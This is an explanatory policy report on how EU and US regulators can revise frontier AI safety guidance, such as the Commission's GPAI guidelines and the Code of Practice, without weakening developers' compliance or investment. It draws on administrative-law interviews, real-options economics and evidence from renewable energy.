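# How AI safety regulators can revise technical guidance without destabilizing compliance

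## What technical guidance is and which frontier AI rules depend on it

Technical guidance is a document in which a regulator explains how it interprets a legal duty, or what would satisfy that duty, without formally binding anyone. Tax authorities, medicines agencies and bank supervisors all publish it. Legislators usually write duties in broad words such as "adequate" or "appropriate", because they cannot foresee every case and amending a statute takes a long time. Guidance fills in the detail, which may be a numerical threshold, a test method or a worked example.

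Few companies have to follow technical guidance on AI safety. They are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their duties began to apply in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026, and begin in New York in January 2027.

A regulator can rewrite guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which is useful because AI changes within months. But a developer may have hired testers, bought security hardware or planned a training run around one version of the guidance, and a new version can make part of that work useless. The developer's risk depends on which kind of text contains the requirement.

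### The ladder of instruments

The statute is at the top. A legislature passes it, it binds everyone within its scope, and only the legislature can change it, except where the statute delegates that power. The EU's AI Act is a statute in this sense, although its formal title is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

Regulation in the narrower sense sits one step below the statute. It is a binding text that a public body issues under a power in the statute. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopts two kinds. Delegated acts adjust or supplement parts of the Act, and implementing acts specify how to apply it.

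Standards bodies write technical standards, which companies may ignore, but a statute can attach a legal benefit to following them. The AI Act does this for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the regulator starts by assuming that the developer meets the matching duty. Developers may also sign and follow a code of practice to show that they meet a duty, but this carries a weaker legal benefit than following a harmonised standard.

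Guidelines rank below that, and informal answers, such as Q&A pages, emails and meetings, rank lowest. Neither binds developers, but both can influence them more than their legal rank suggests, because a developer that departs from the regulator's stated interpretation has to persuade the regulator, or eventually a court, that it is wrong.

### Where the detail sits in the European Union

The AI Act has two tiers of duty for general-purpose models. Every provider (the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the market) must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these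 duties. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that it leaves unclear what assessing and mitigating systemic risks means in practice.

The main technical guidance is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025, C(2025) 5045), which sets out who has to comply. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" but gives no test for it. Under the test in the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative. For example, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech falls outside the category.

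The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission can change it only by delegated act, whereas it can change the 10²³ figure by reissuing its own guidelines. It already changed that figure once, between the consultation draft and the final text, after concluding that some of its reference models were non-commercial research projects and unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

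An annex to the guidelines blurs this division because it explains how to count compute towards both thresholds. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for safety evaluations does not count, nor does compute for publicly accessible synthetic data. The European Commission warns that the list of exclusions may change, which could move a model above or below the statutory threshold even if the threshold itself stays the same. Such a change would affect developers early, because they must estimate compute before a large training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10²⁵.

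The guidelines do not legally bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on the guidelines. In paragraph 116, it promises to review them "as soon as it becomes necessary", without setting a regular interval, and reserves the right to amend or withdraw them.

The Commission had very probably not used that right by late August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one passage and to 28 April 2026 in another, which could suggest a revision, but these dates are almost certainly mistakes. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives only 18 July 2025. The Swedish version, the European Commission's *Riktlinjer om omfattningen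 av skyldigheterna för leverantörer av AI-modeller för allmänna ändamål* (2025), still showed that date on 25 August 2026. The overview page, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions no second version, and the content that Mayer Brown describes, including the 10²³ figure, matches the 2025 text.

The guidelines cover who must comply, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025, covers how. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a summary for laboratory staff, lists the working requirements. Some are exact, such as the requirement to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure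 within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. Others leave room for judgement, such as the requirement for security measures "appropriate" to a goal that the company sets for itself, subject to a minimum.

Once the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models) and the AI Board (the member states' representatives) have judged a code adequate, enforcement against its signatories concentrates on whether they keep to it, and their fines may be lower. The European Commission reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards and calls the Code a temporary tool until such standards exist. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, confirms the distinction. Commentators often overstate the Code's legal effect, as CSET did when it wrote that signing brings a presumption of conformity.

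OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, and Meta has declined. A company that has not signed the Code must show compliance by other means, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. A revision of the Code would probably affect Meta too, because the Code would still be the point of comparison.

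The Code is meant to be temporary, but it may last a long time. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Standards bodies had also missed two deadlines for standards on high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in 2026, but this does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the postponement was still under negotiation.

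More detailed material is also accumulating beneath the Code. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which deals with who inside a company answers for systemic risk. The report includes a detailed checklist. Such a report has no obvious place on the ladder, but a cautious compliance department will probably follow the checklist anyway.

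### The start of European enforcement

For the first year the duties applied but the European Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require mitigation, order a model off the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official answer on the Commission's help site, says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keeps the formal powers in reserve. Developers can learn a good deal about what to expect from this answer, though it is the least formal kind of guidance.

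The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed the Office expected companies to have checked their models against the criteria, drafted their documentation and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters another way. The Code is voluntary, but that last expectation gives it considerable weight.

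Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said some developers got no safety request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

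*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. Part of the enforcement procedure was still in draft that autumn. Under the draft described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing fines, up to a cap of ten years.

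### Where the detail sits in the United States

California's SB 53 sets its thresholds and reporting deadlines in the statute itself. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and it is stricter for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

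SB 53 relies on companies to decide the substance of their safety work. Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, secures model weights (the files that contain the trained model) and works with third parties. Kodama and Chen note that a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California's nearest equivalent to a revision of guidance is therefore a company rewriting its own framework, so the state can do little to destabilize compliance but also has little control over the details.

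New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows the Californian model but is somewhat stricter. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adds that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services registers developers and will oversee incident reporting, and the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office receiving incident reports will eventually have to explain what counts as an incident, so New York may well produce technical guidance before California does.

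At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has offered a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework since 2023. In autumn 2026, binding duties were still only proposed in bills. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes one that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

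The routes for changing all these texts differ widely.

| Text | Who may change it | Procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Legislation on a Commission proposal; the 2026 amendment took about six months from proposal to adoption |
| 10²⁵ FLOP threshold | Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or Council can block |
| Detailed procedure for evaluations and fines | Commission | Implementing act |
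| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies | Drafting at the Commission's request, then publication in the EU's Official Journal |
| Code of Practice | AI Office, with developers and experts | The AI Office facilitates a redraft; the Office and the AI Board assess whether the code is adequate |
| Guidelines of July 2025 | Commission | Its own decision; it invites input through future consultations but fixes no steps |
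| SB 53 | California Legislature | New bill; from 2027 the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to key definitions each year |
| A developer's framework under SB 53 | The developer | Publication of the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change |
| RAISE Act | New York Legislature | New bill |

The Commission's guidelines are the easiest of the public texts to change, followed by the Code. Most of the risk of a badly handled revision comes from these two.

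### What makes a revision destabilizing

A revision is destabilizing when it weakens compliance with the duty behind the guidance. Developers' complaints are a poor measure of this, because developers will complain about almost any revision that costs them money. An outsider can look for weakened compliance in four places.

A developer may delay a contract for external testing or a security upgrade until it knows what the next version of the guidance will require. A company may also comply only on paper, rewriting its documents to match the new wording without changing its tests and safeguards. Paper compliance is the hardest of these responses to detect. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results.

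Withdrawal from a code, or from one of its chapters, is easier to see but needs careful interpretation. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, before there was any revision to object to, and there are so few signatories that one departure for unrelated reasons could look like a trend.

The last sign is a dispute over which version applies. For example, a developer might answer an information request under the old text and the regulator might judge the answer under the new one. Mayer Brown's stray dates are a mild case of the same confusion, even though the Commission had apparently not changed the text involved.

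## How changes in guidance affect compliance and trust

Developers may legally ignore guidance, so a revision can disturb compliance only if they were following the old version. Heavily regulated firms usually do follow guidance, but for different reasons. A firm that fears a fine will probably react to a revision differently from one that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator.

*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, by Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, gives detailed evidence on those reasons. Parrillo studied American agencies for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a public body that advises agencies on procedure. Between September 2016 and July 2017, he interviewed 135 people across eight areas of regulation, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes and without a fixed list of questions. Nearly half worked in industry, about a quarter were career officials, and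 most of the others came from campaign groups and unions. He started with well-connected people and found further interviewees by asking those he interviewed for names.

Parrillo relied on interviewees' accounts of what firms do and why, and did not measure compliance himself. He found interviewees through referrals, which favoured people close to government. Of the 100 who worked outside the agencies, 58 were former agency officials. He also asked mainly why firms follow guidance and when agencies allow departures from it, so his material on revisions is incidental.

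### Four pressures, and how far they reach AI developers

Firms are under the most pressure to follow guidance when they need the agency's permission before they can sell anything. A former senior official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Parrillo that applicants have two rules: find out what the agency wants, then "do it and don't argue". Drug companies follow even draft FDA guidance, and design trials costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars around the agency's guidance. The pressure falls once the agency has less to withhold. A pesticide maker with a registered product can tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "thanks, we're not interested". A paper mill can keep operating on its old permit while the EPA considers a new one, so it can argue harder than a carmaker that cannot ship a car without a certificate.

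Neither the EU nor California requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model. A developer that notifies the European Commission of a very large model does not have to wait for an answer. Much of the evidence for near-automatic obedience to guidance comes from products that need approval, such as drugs and pesticides, so it should not be applied to AI.

Continuous monitoring does carry over, at least to Europe. American banks face an examination by one agency or another about once a year, under regulations so complicated that every bank breaks some of them. They follow guidance to build up goodwill for the day an examiner finds a mistake. "If you lose the trust of the agency, nothing else matters," a former Federal Reserve official would tell clients. Another interviewee estimated that a bank would not antagonize its regulator over a business line worth $10 million or $20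 million, but might over one worth $100 million.

Some of Parrillo's interviewees thought companies exaggerate the danger of retaliation, especially by the FDA. But some quantitative evidence suggests that a good record helps. Parrillo cites Christopher Decker's study of environmental permits in six states from 1990 to 1998, which found that companies with fewer violations got their permits faster.

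The AI Office's preference for informal dialogue gives developers a similar incentive to stay on good terms with the regulator. Some developers were not sent the first safety requests because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission, and the others could see the advantage. California receives incident reports but has no equivalent of the bank examiner, so developers have less of a relationship with the state to protect.

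A third pressure comes from inside the firm. In drug companies, regulatory affairs staff, usually scientists or engineers, handle most dealings with the FDA. Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA lawyer who now advises companies, said these staff regard disagreement with the agency as failure and treat guidance as law. Bank compliance officers reportedly do not care whether an instruction comes from guidance or a regulation. Parrillo warns that there is little public data on how much authority such staff have.

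The strength of this pressure is harder to judge at AI companies. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on fairness, privacy, safety and related matters. They found that the work has become more professional and routine, but that staff often lack training and organizational support. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments. The studies also cover the industry at large, so they are a weak guide to safety teams at frontier developers.

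Workplace safety may be a closer parallel. Baruch Fellner, a lawyer for employers, told Parrillo that the most sophisticated companies "know more than OSHA", the federal workplace safety agency, and therefore find its guidance frustrating. Researchers at frontier developers design many of the evaluations that a regulator would want to put into guidance. They will probably judge a revision on its technical merits and do little to support it inside the company if they think it is wrong. In California, compliance staff mostly look after the company's own framework, so they are even less likely to advocate for state guidance.

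The last pressure is the expected cost of enforcement, which Parrillo breaks down into the chance of detection, the cost of the proceeding whatever its outcome, the chance of losing and the size of the sanction. Detection is easier in a concentrated industry. Eric Schaeffer, a former head of civil enforcement at the EPA, said guidance has a big impact on the few companies that make cars, in contrast to the thousands of workshops that modify them. The AI Office has only a few companies to watch, but it may struggle to check what they report.

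Interviewees often said bad publicity was the consequence they feared most. Jonathan Karpoff has reviewed measurements of its effect on companies' market value. When a company is accused of harming its own customers or investors, it loses more market value than it later pays in penalties and settlements, and as much as seven times more in cases of accounting fraud. When the victims are outsiders, as with pollution, the loss roughly matches the penalties, so the publicity itself seems to cost little. Many of the harms that frontier AI rules address would fall on outsiders, so publicity may discipline developers less than regulators hope, unless it also alarms business customers.

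The EU can impose much larger sanctions than California. For a developer under SB 53's stricter duties, California's maximum penalty per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with up to 3% in the EU. People in banking and environmental law told Parrillo that firms hardly notice fines that are small relative to their revenue. The Commission can also order a model off the market. The nearest American equivalent is exclusion from Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and such exclusions have closed whole hospitals. Health providers take the threat seriously because the government excludes three to four thousand people and firms a year. The Commission's powers are still too new for developers to judge how willing it is to use them.

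AI companies in the EU follow guidance mainly because of their relationship with the AI Office and because they fear enforcement. A clumsy revision is therefore riskier there than at the FDA, where a drug company that no longer trusts the agency still needs its approval.

California looks more like the areas where Parrillo found weak pressure to follow guidance, such as OSHA's regulation of smaller employers and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work. OSHA inspects smaller employers about once a century on average, and a former OSHA official said the "average" construction company or manufacturer follows its guidance "not at all". David Vladeck, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC, said guidance could not move "the goal posts" for reputable firms, because enforcement succeeds only against firms that fall below an accepted norm. He recalled one exception, the 2009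 guidance on paid endorsements, which restored an old norm that social media had disrupted. If California issues guidance on SB 53, it will probably have more success writing down what most developers already do than asking for something new.

### What a revision sets off inside a company

Someone has to read revised guidance before a company can follow it, and that person may not be a lawyer. The general counsel of a Fortune 500 company told Parrillo that nobody in her department searched systematically for guidance and that product safety and quality staff found it instead. At a frontier developer, the reader is likely to be on a policy or safety team.

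Staff then do a gap analysis, going through the text line by line and sorting its requirements into those the company already meets, those that need only new wording, and those that need new work. If the new version asks for a different way to measure how much a model helps with cyberattacks, engineers have to write new tasks, run them on older models to get a baseline, and perhaps find outside evaluators. The company must then retrain the people who run the tests and those who decide on release. Finally, it rewrites its framework, model documentation, and internal instructions.

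These steps take very different amounts of time. Suppose a company needs two weeks to update its documents and twelve weeks to rebuild its tests, and starts both on the day a new version of the guidance appears.

| Time between revisions | Share of time the documents match the current text | Share of time the tests match it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 78 weeks | 97% | 85% |
| 16 weeks | 88% | 25% |

On the faster cycle, the company looks compliant on paper almost all the time, but its tests are out of date for three weeks in every four, even if everyone acts in good faith.

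Sociologists of law call paper compliance "symbolic compliance", since policies, committees and reports take the place of changed conduct. The company in the table drifts into symbolic compliance at first, but may later choose it once managers see that the last two sets of tests became obsolete soon after they were finished. They can spend less on the third revision by changing the documents and doing the least testing that the new wording allows.

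People who argued for full compliance also lose standing. An environmental lawyer at a Fortune 100 company told Parrillo that he disliked EPA announcements that a requirement was a low enforcement priority, even though they favoured industry, because he could no longer tell colleagues that "rules are rules". Klasmeier said that FDA guidance on legal requirements was often so unclear that it bred "nihilism" and "cynicism" about compliance. Both were complaining about soft or vague guidance, and neither mentioned frequent revision. Frequent revision probably has the same effect, since it also leaves compliance staff without a fixed rule to cite, but this is an inference from interviews.

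Parrillo cites statistical studies by Peter May and Robert Wood and by Søren Winter and May as signs that clear and consistent regulation improves compliance. The studies were about inspectors' enforcement styles and environmental regulations rather than revised guidance, so they are only indirect evidence of the effects of changing guidance.

Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied the EPA's "audit policy", a 1995 guidance document that promised lower penalties to companies that audited themselves and disclosed the violations they found. Using data from 1993 to 2003, they found that companies that disclosed violations had fewer inspections afterwards, and that companies that adopted internal audits performed better environmentally than comparable firms. So guidance can change what firms do as well as what they write. But a company is unlikely to disclose violations if it expects the agency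 to withdraw the promise of lower penalties.

How quickly firms comply also depends on whether a revision loosens or tightens a requirement. Parrillo points out that firms need no pressure to follow guidance that loosens a requirement, because it lets them do what they already wanted to do. A regulator that relaxes a testing requirement and restores it a year later should expect firms to act on the relaxation at once but take much longer to comply with the restored requirement, since they may have moved their testers to other work by then.

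### Predictability and equal treatment

Firms may stop trusting a regulator to be predictable in what it wants, or to treat them the same as their competitors. Parrillo's interviewees cared about both, and a revision can damage one kind of trust without damaging the other.

Predictability often matters more to firms than the content of the guidance. James Conrad, formerly a lawyer for the chemical industry, said that "you just want an answer" and that firms don't want to invest in something and then have to switch. A former Medicare official thought that health providers cared more about knowing the rule than about getting a better one. A change can therefore reduce trust in the regulator somewhat, even if the new version is more lenient. Firms that have invested in the old version also tend to defend it, so their opposition is weak evidence that the new one is worse.

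Companies also need to trust that a regulator will treat their competitors the same way. Adam Kushner, another former head of civil enforcement at the EPA, used to tell companies that considered the agency's penalty policy arbitrary that it was at least "equal arbitrariness". The EPA could not find every violation itself and needed companies to come forward, which they did only if they could predict the penalty and expected rivals to face the same one. AI regulators also depend heavily on disclosure, because developers hold most of the test results and incident logs. If developers stop trusting that they will be treated predictably or equally, the first sign might be fewer or vaguer incident reports.

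A published revision that applies to everyone from the same date makes the Commission's guidance less predictable but still treats companies equally. A quiet concession to one company mainly harms equal treatment, which is why Parrillo recommends "principled flexibility", in which the agency publishes its reasons for each departure from guidance and extends the same treatment to similar cases.

Changing guidance can even restore trust. Andrew DeLaski, a campaigner, says refrigerator makers "cried bloody murder" when they found that a competitor was running a required energy test less strictly than they were. The Department of Energy settled the matter with guidance that made everyone test the same way. DeLaski accepts that guidance sometimes has to change, but he wants the changes to be public, explained, and the same for all firms.

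Because the AI Office talks to developers in private, it is hard to see whether it treats them equally. One developer might learn in a meeting how the Office reads a clause, while another learns it months later from revised guidelines. Drug companies find out when rivals depart from FDA guidance, even though the proceedings are confidential, and AI developers would probably find out faster because there are only a handful of them. In California, each developer writes its own framework, so rivals already work to different standards, and equal treatment can only mean that the state enforces each framework with the same vigour.

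Predictability also depends on who controls the regulator. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that the AI Office, as a Commission department, has no legal independence. Developers may therefore suspect that a revision reflects a change of political priorities, whatever its technical justification. A speaker in U.S. *Senate Hearing 114-517* made a similar complaint, objecting that guidance "can be changed at the whim of an agency" as administrations come and go. However, this political grievance does not show that firms complied less.

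None of the measurements above compares trust before and after a reversal. The claim that reversals destroy trust is based on what interviewees said they value, which is decent evidence that reversals reduce trust but doesn't show by how much.

In the clearest case in Parrillo's study of a revision that weakened compliance, the cause was weaker enforcement rather than a loss of trust. American landowners need a permit to discharge pollutants into "waters of the United States", a phrase whose meaning the courts have disputed for decades. After a confusing Supreme Court decision in 2006, the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers issued new guidance that left many cases unclear, and in those cases officials had to investigate the property before they could sue. In 2008 the EPA's director of water enforcement wrote in an internal email that the agency lacked the resources for this, "thereby reducing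 oversight and increasing incentives for noncompliance". An official at a public interest group said that enforcement remained too weak for years. The evidence is an email and an interview, with no count of illegal discharges, and the court's decision had forced the agencies to act. Still, the mechanism is plausible and would apply to the AI Office. If a revision makes each case take more work to prove, a small enforcement team will bring fewer cases, and developers will have less reason to comply.

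### When guidance no longer fits

A regulator can also lose trust by failing to revise its guidance. Firms under strong pressure keep following guidance they no longer believe in. The former Medicare official told Parrillo that lawyers typically advised health providers to invest in line with the guidance even if it made no sense.

The same could easily happen in AI. Suppose guidance recommends a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and every new model now scores close to the maximum. Developers would keep running the test because the regulator expects it, even though the scores would no longer distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Their staff would conclude that the test was for show. Too little revision can produce symbolic compliance, just as too much can.

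The nearest evidence concerns drafts that an agency never finishes. Parrillo told a congressional committee that the FDA had sometimes left guidance in draft indefinitely (*Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo*, 2018). Firms could not tell whether the agency supported a draft but lacked the staff to finish it, or whether its officials disagreed about the content. Some firms followed the draft and others did not, which harmed both predictability and equal treatment. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, has made a similar complaint. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, PhRMA cited the FDA's medical devices centre as a model because the centre aims to act on 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of public comment. Interviews and lobbying are weak evidence, and a neglected draft is not quite the same as final guidance that has aged. But in both cases,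 firms complain that they cannot tell whether the agency still stands by the text.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues go further and argue that some uncertainty is useful. Developers, auditors and regulators learn what an abstract duty requires by trying to meet it, and a regulator that fixes the details too early cuts this learning short. Their argument is theoretical, and they cite surveys that link legal uncertainty to uneven readiness for compliance. The argument supports revising guidance once people have learned something, but gives little support for revising it often. On the 16-week cycle in the table, a developer would use each version's tests for only four weeks, which is hardly long enough to find out whether they work.

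## How the prospect of revision affects investment

Developers can also put off work that a future revision might affect. Whether this makes sense for a company depends largely on how much of its spending it could recover if the guidance changed. It can use a server for other work, but it cannot resell tests written around one regulator's definition of cyber risk.

The standard theory comes from *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 book by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. They argue that a firm that cannot recover its money and is free to wait should invest only when the expected benefits exceed the cost by some margin, because investing today gives up the chance to learn something first. The usual advice, to invest whenever the expected benefits exceed the cost, leaves out the value of that chance. The margin can be large. In Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel's simulations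 in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), it was sometimes best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend $40 million now on tests and security measures that follow the current guidance. The work is worth $70 million to the developer if the guidance stands, through lower legal risk and easier dealings with the regulator, but only $10 million if the regulator revises the guidance. The developer estimates a 30% chance of a revision within the year.

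If the developer invests now, its expected net gain is $12 million (0.7 × $70m + 0.3 × $10m − $40m). If it waits a year, it can see what the regulator does and build only if the text stands. Waiting therefore gives it a 70% chance of gaining $30 million a year later, which at a discount rate of 10% is worth 0.7 × $30m / 1.1, or about $19 million today. So the developer should wait, even though investing now would be profitable.

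If the chance of revision is *p*, investing now is worth 30 − 60*p* million dollars and waiting is worth 30(1 − *p*)/1.1 million dollars. The two are equal when *p* is 1/12, so waiting is worth more unless the chance of revision is below about 8%. A developer that ignored the option to wait would invest whenever the chance of revision was under 50%.

Suppose the regulator promises a legacy clause that keeps work begun under the old version worth $50 million after a revision. Investing now is then the better choice, however likely a revision is.

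| Chance of revision | Invest now | Wait a year | Invest now, with the legacy clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $27m | $26m | $29m |
| 10% | $24m | $25m | $28m |
| 30% | $12m | $19m | $24m |
| 50% | $0m | $14m | $20m |
| 70% | −$12m | $8m | $16m |

The clause works because it reduces the loss from investing too early, which is the loss that waiting protects against. A less generous clause would work nearly as well. If it guaranteed only that the developer would get its $40 million back, investing now would still be better than waiting unless revision were certain.

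This simplified example assumes that the developer knows the odds, faces one possible revision on one date, and is indifferent to risk. It also assumes that a revision can only hurt the developer, and that going without the tests for a year costs it nothing beyond the discount rate. On that last assumption, the developer would wait nearly six years to learn whether the guidance will be revised, which no real company would do.

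The legacy clause's estimated effect depends most on the assumption that a developer that waits will build nothing if the regulator revises the text. In practice, it would probably build to the new version. If it could do so at the same cost and for the same $70 million benefit, waiting would yield a net $30 million one year later whether or not the regulator revised the text. That is worth about $27 million today, which is more than investing now would yield at a 30% chance of revision, even with the clause. The clause would have to preserve about $61 million of the original $70 million to make investing now the better choice again. A weak legacy clause may therefore do little if developers expect the next version to be just as worthwhile to follow.

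A strong clause protecting work begun under the old rules can also make companies invest too early. *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty* models investors who sell renewable power at a guaranteed price. In the model, they are willing to invest sooner when a cut in the guarantee becomes more likely, and sooner still when the cut would be larger, presumably because those who sign early keep the old terms. AI developers could similarly rush to start work under an old version of the guidance that the regulator already considers inadequate.

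Waiting also makes sense only if the firm will learn something in the meantime. In a separate paper, Pindyck distinguishes technical uncertainty, which a firm resolves only by going ahead with a project, from uncertainty about outside costs, which change regardless of whether the firm builds. A developer can find out whether a new test for dangerous biological capabilities works only by building it, but building it won't show whether the regulator will still want the test next year. The prospect of revision should therefore discourage large spending on final versions more than it discourages pilot projects.

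### Renewable energy and the fear of reversal

The best evidence that firms behave this way comes from the American electricity industry. Many states have adopted renewable portfolio standards, which require electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from renewable sources. A wind farm built to meet a standard is expensive, lasts for decades and is worth much less if the state drops the standard. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) examines whether firms built less where they had reason to doubt that the standard would last.

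Fabrizio could not observe those doubts directly, so she used each state's record on electricity restructuring. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them. Fabrizio treated a repeal as a sign that the state might also go back on its renewable standard. She then compared annual investment before and after the standards took effect, using plant data from 1990 to 2010.

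The detailed figures come from *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), slides that Fabrizio presented two years before publication, so the final figures may differ a little. In states without a repeal, average new renewable capacity rose by 176 megawatts a year after the standard, from 28 to 204. In states with a repeal, it rose by 63, from 45 to 108. Once Fabrizio controlled for electricity prices, politics, existing capacity and fixed differences between states, the standards had almost no detectable effect in states with a repeal.

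Fabrizio offers good evidence that her results don't simply reflect states with a repeal being bad places to build. She separated unmet demand from a state's own standard from unmet demand in the surrounding region. In states with a repeal, investors responded much less to the state's own standard but no less to regional demand. A generally poor business climate should have reduced both responses. She also got similar results when she predicted repeals from features of state government, such as whether voters elect the utility commissioners.

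The sample includes only eight repeals, and the threat was more severe than a revision of guidance. Investors feared that a state would repeal a binding law that had created their market. A developer that has to rework its tests loses much less, so the effect on AI safety spending is probably smaller than the one Fabrizio found.

Investors seem to have judged one policy by how the state had treated another. The European Commission may face the same problem. When the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in 2026, developers of general-purpose models may have concluded that their own deadlines could move too.

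The regional result is more encouraging, because it suggests that firms keep investing when there is another source of demand for the same asset. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share core priorities with international approaches. If a developer can use the same cyber tests for its Californian framework and for the EU Code, a European revision destroys less of the tests' value. Investments in meeting requirements that only one regulator imposes don't have this protection.

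### Strict, unclear and changing requirements

The investors in Fabrizio's study knew what the standards required and doubted only whether they would last. Companies that complain about "regulatory uncertainty" often confuse this doubt with two other problems. A requirement can be strict, which makes it expensive to meet even when everyone understands it and expects it to stay. It can also be unclear, so that a company cannot tell what would satisfy the regulator, even if the text has not changed in ten years.

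The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a requirement is too strict, the regulator can relax it. If it is unclear, the regulator can explain it. If developers expect it to change, the regulator can commit to keeping it or protect the work they have already done. Relaxing a strict requirement does not help a developer that mainly fears the next change, and may add to that fear.

The evidence on unclear requirements comes from medical devices. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) studied how long the FDA took to approve high-risk devices such as pacemakers and heart valves. The first device in a new FDA product category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the next one. An earlier and fuller version of the study, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), covers 847 approvals from 1977 to 2007.

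The first device in a category seemed to take longer to approve because neither the company nor the reviewers had a settled idea of what the application should contain. Stern found little support for the explanation that reviewers need time to understand a new technology. Some heart devices were the first in their category although the FDA had already approved others that worked in much the same way, and these still took 5 to 7 months longer. Stern repeats the story of Acorn Cardiovascular, which believed in 2002 that it was close to approval. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

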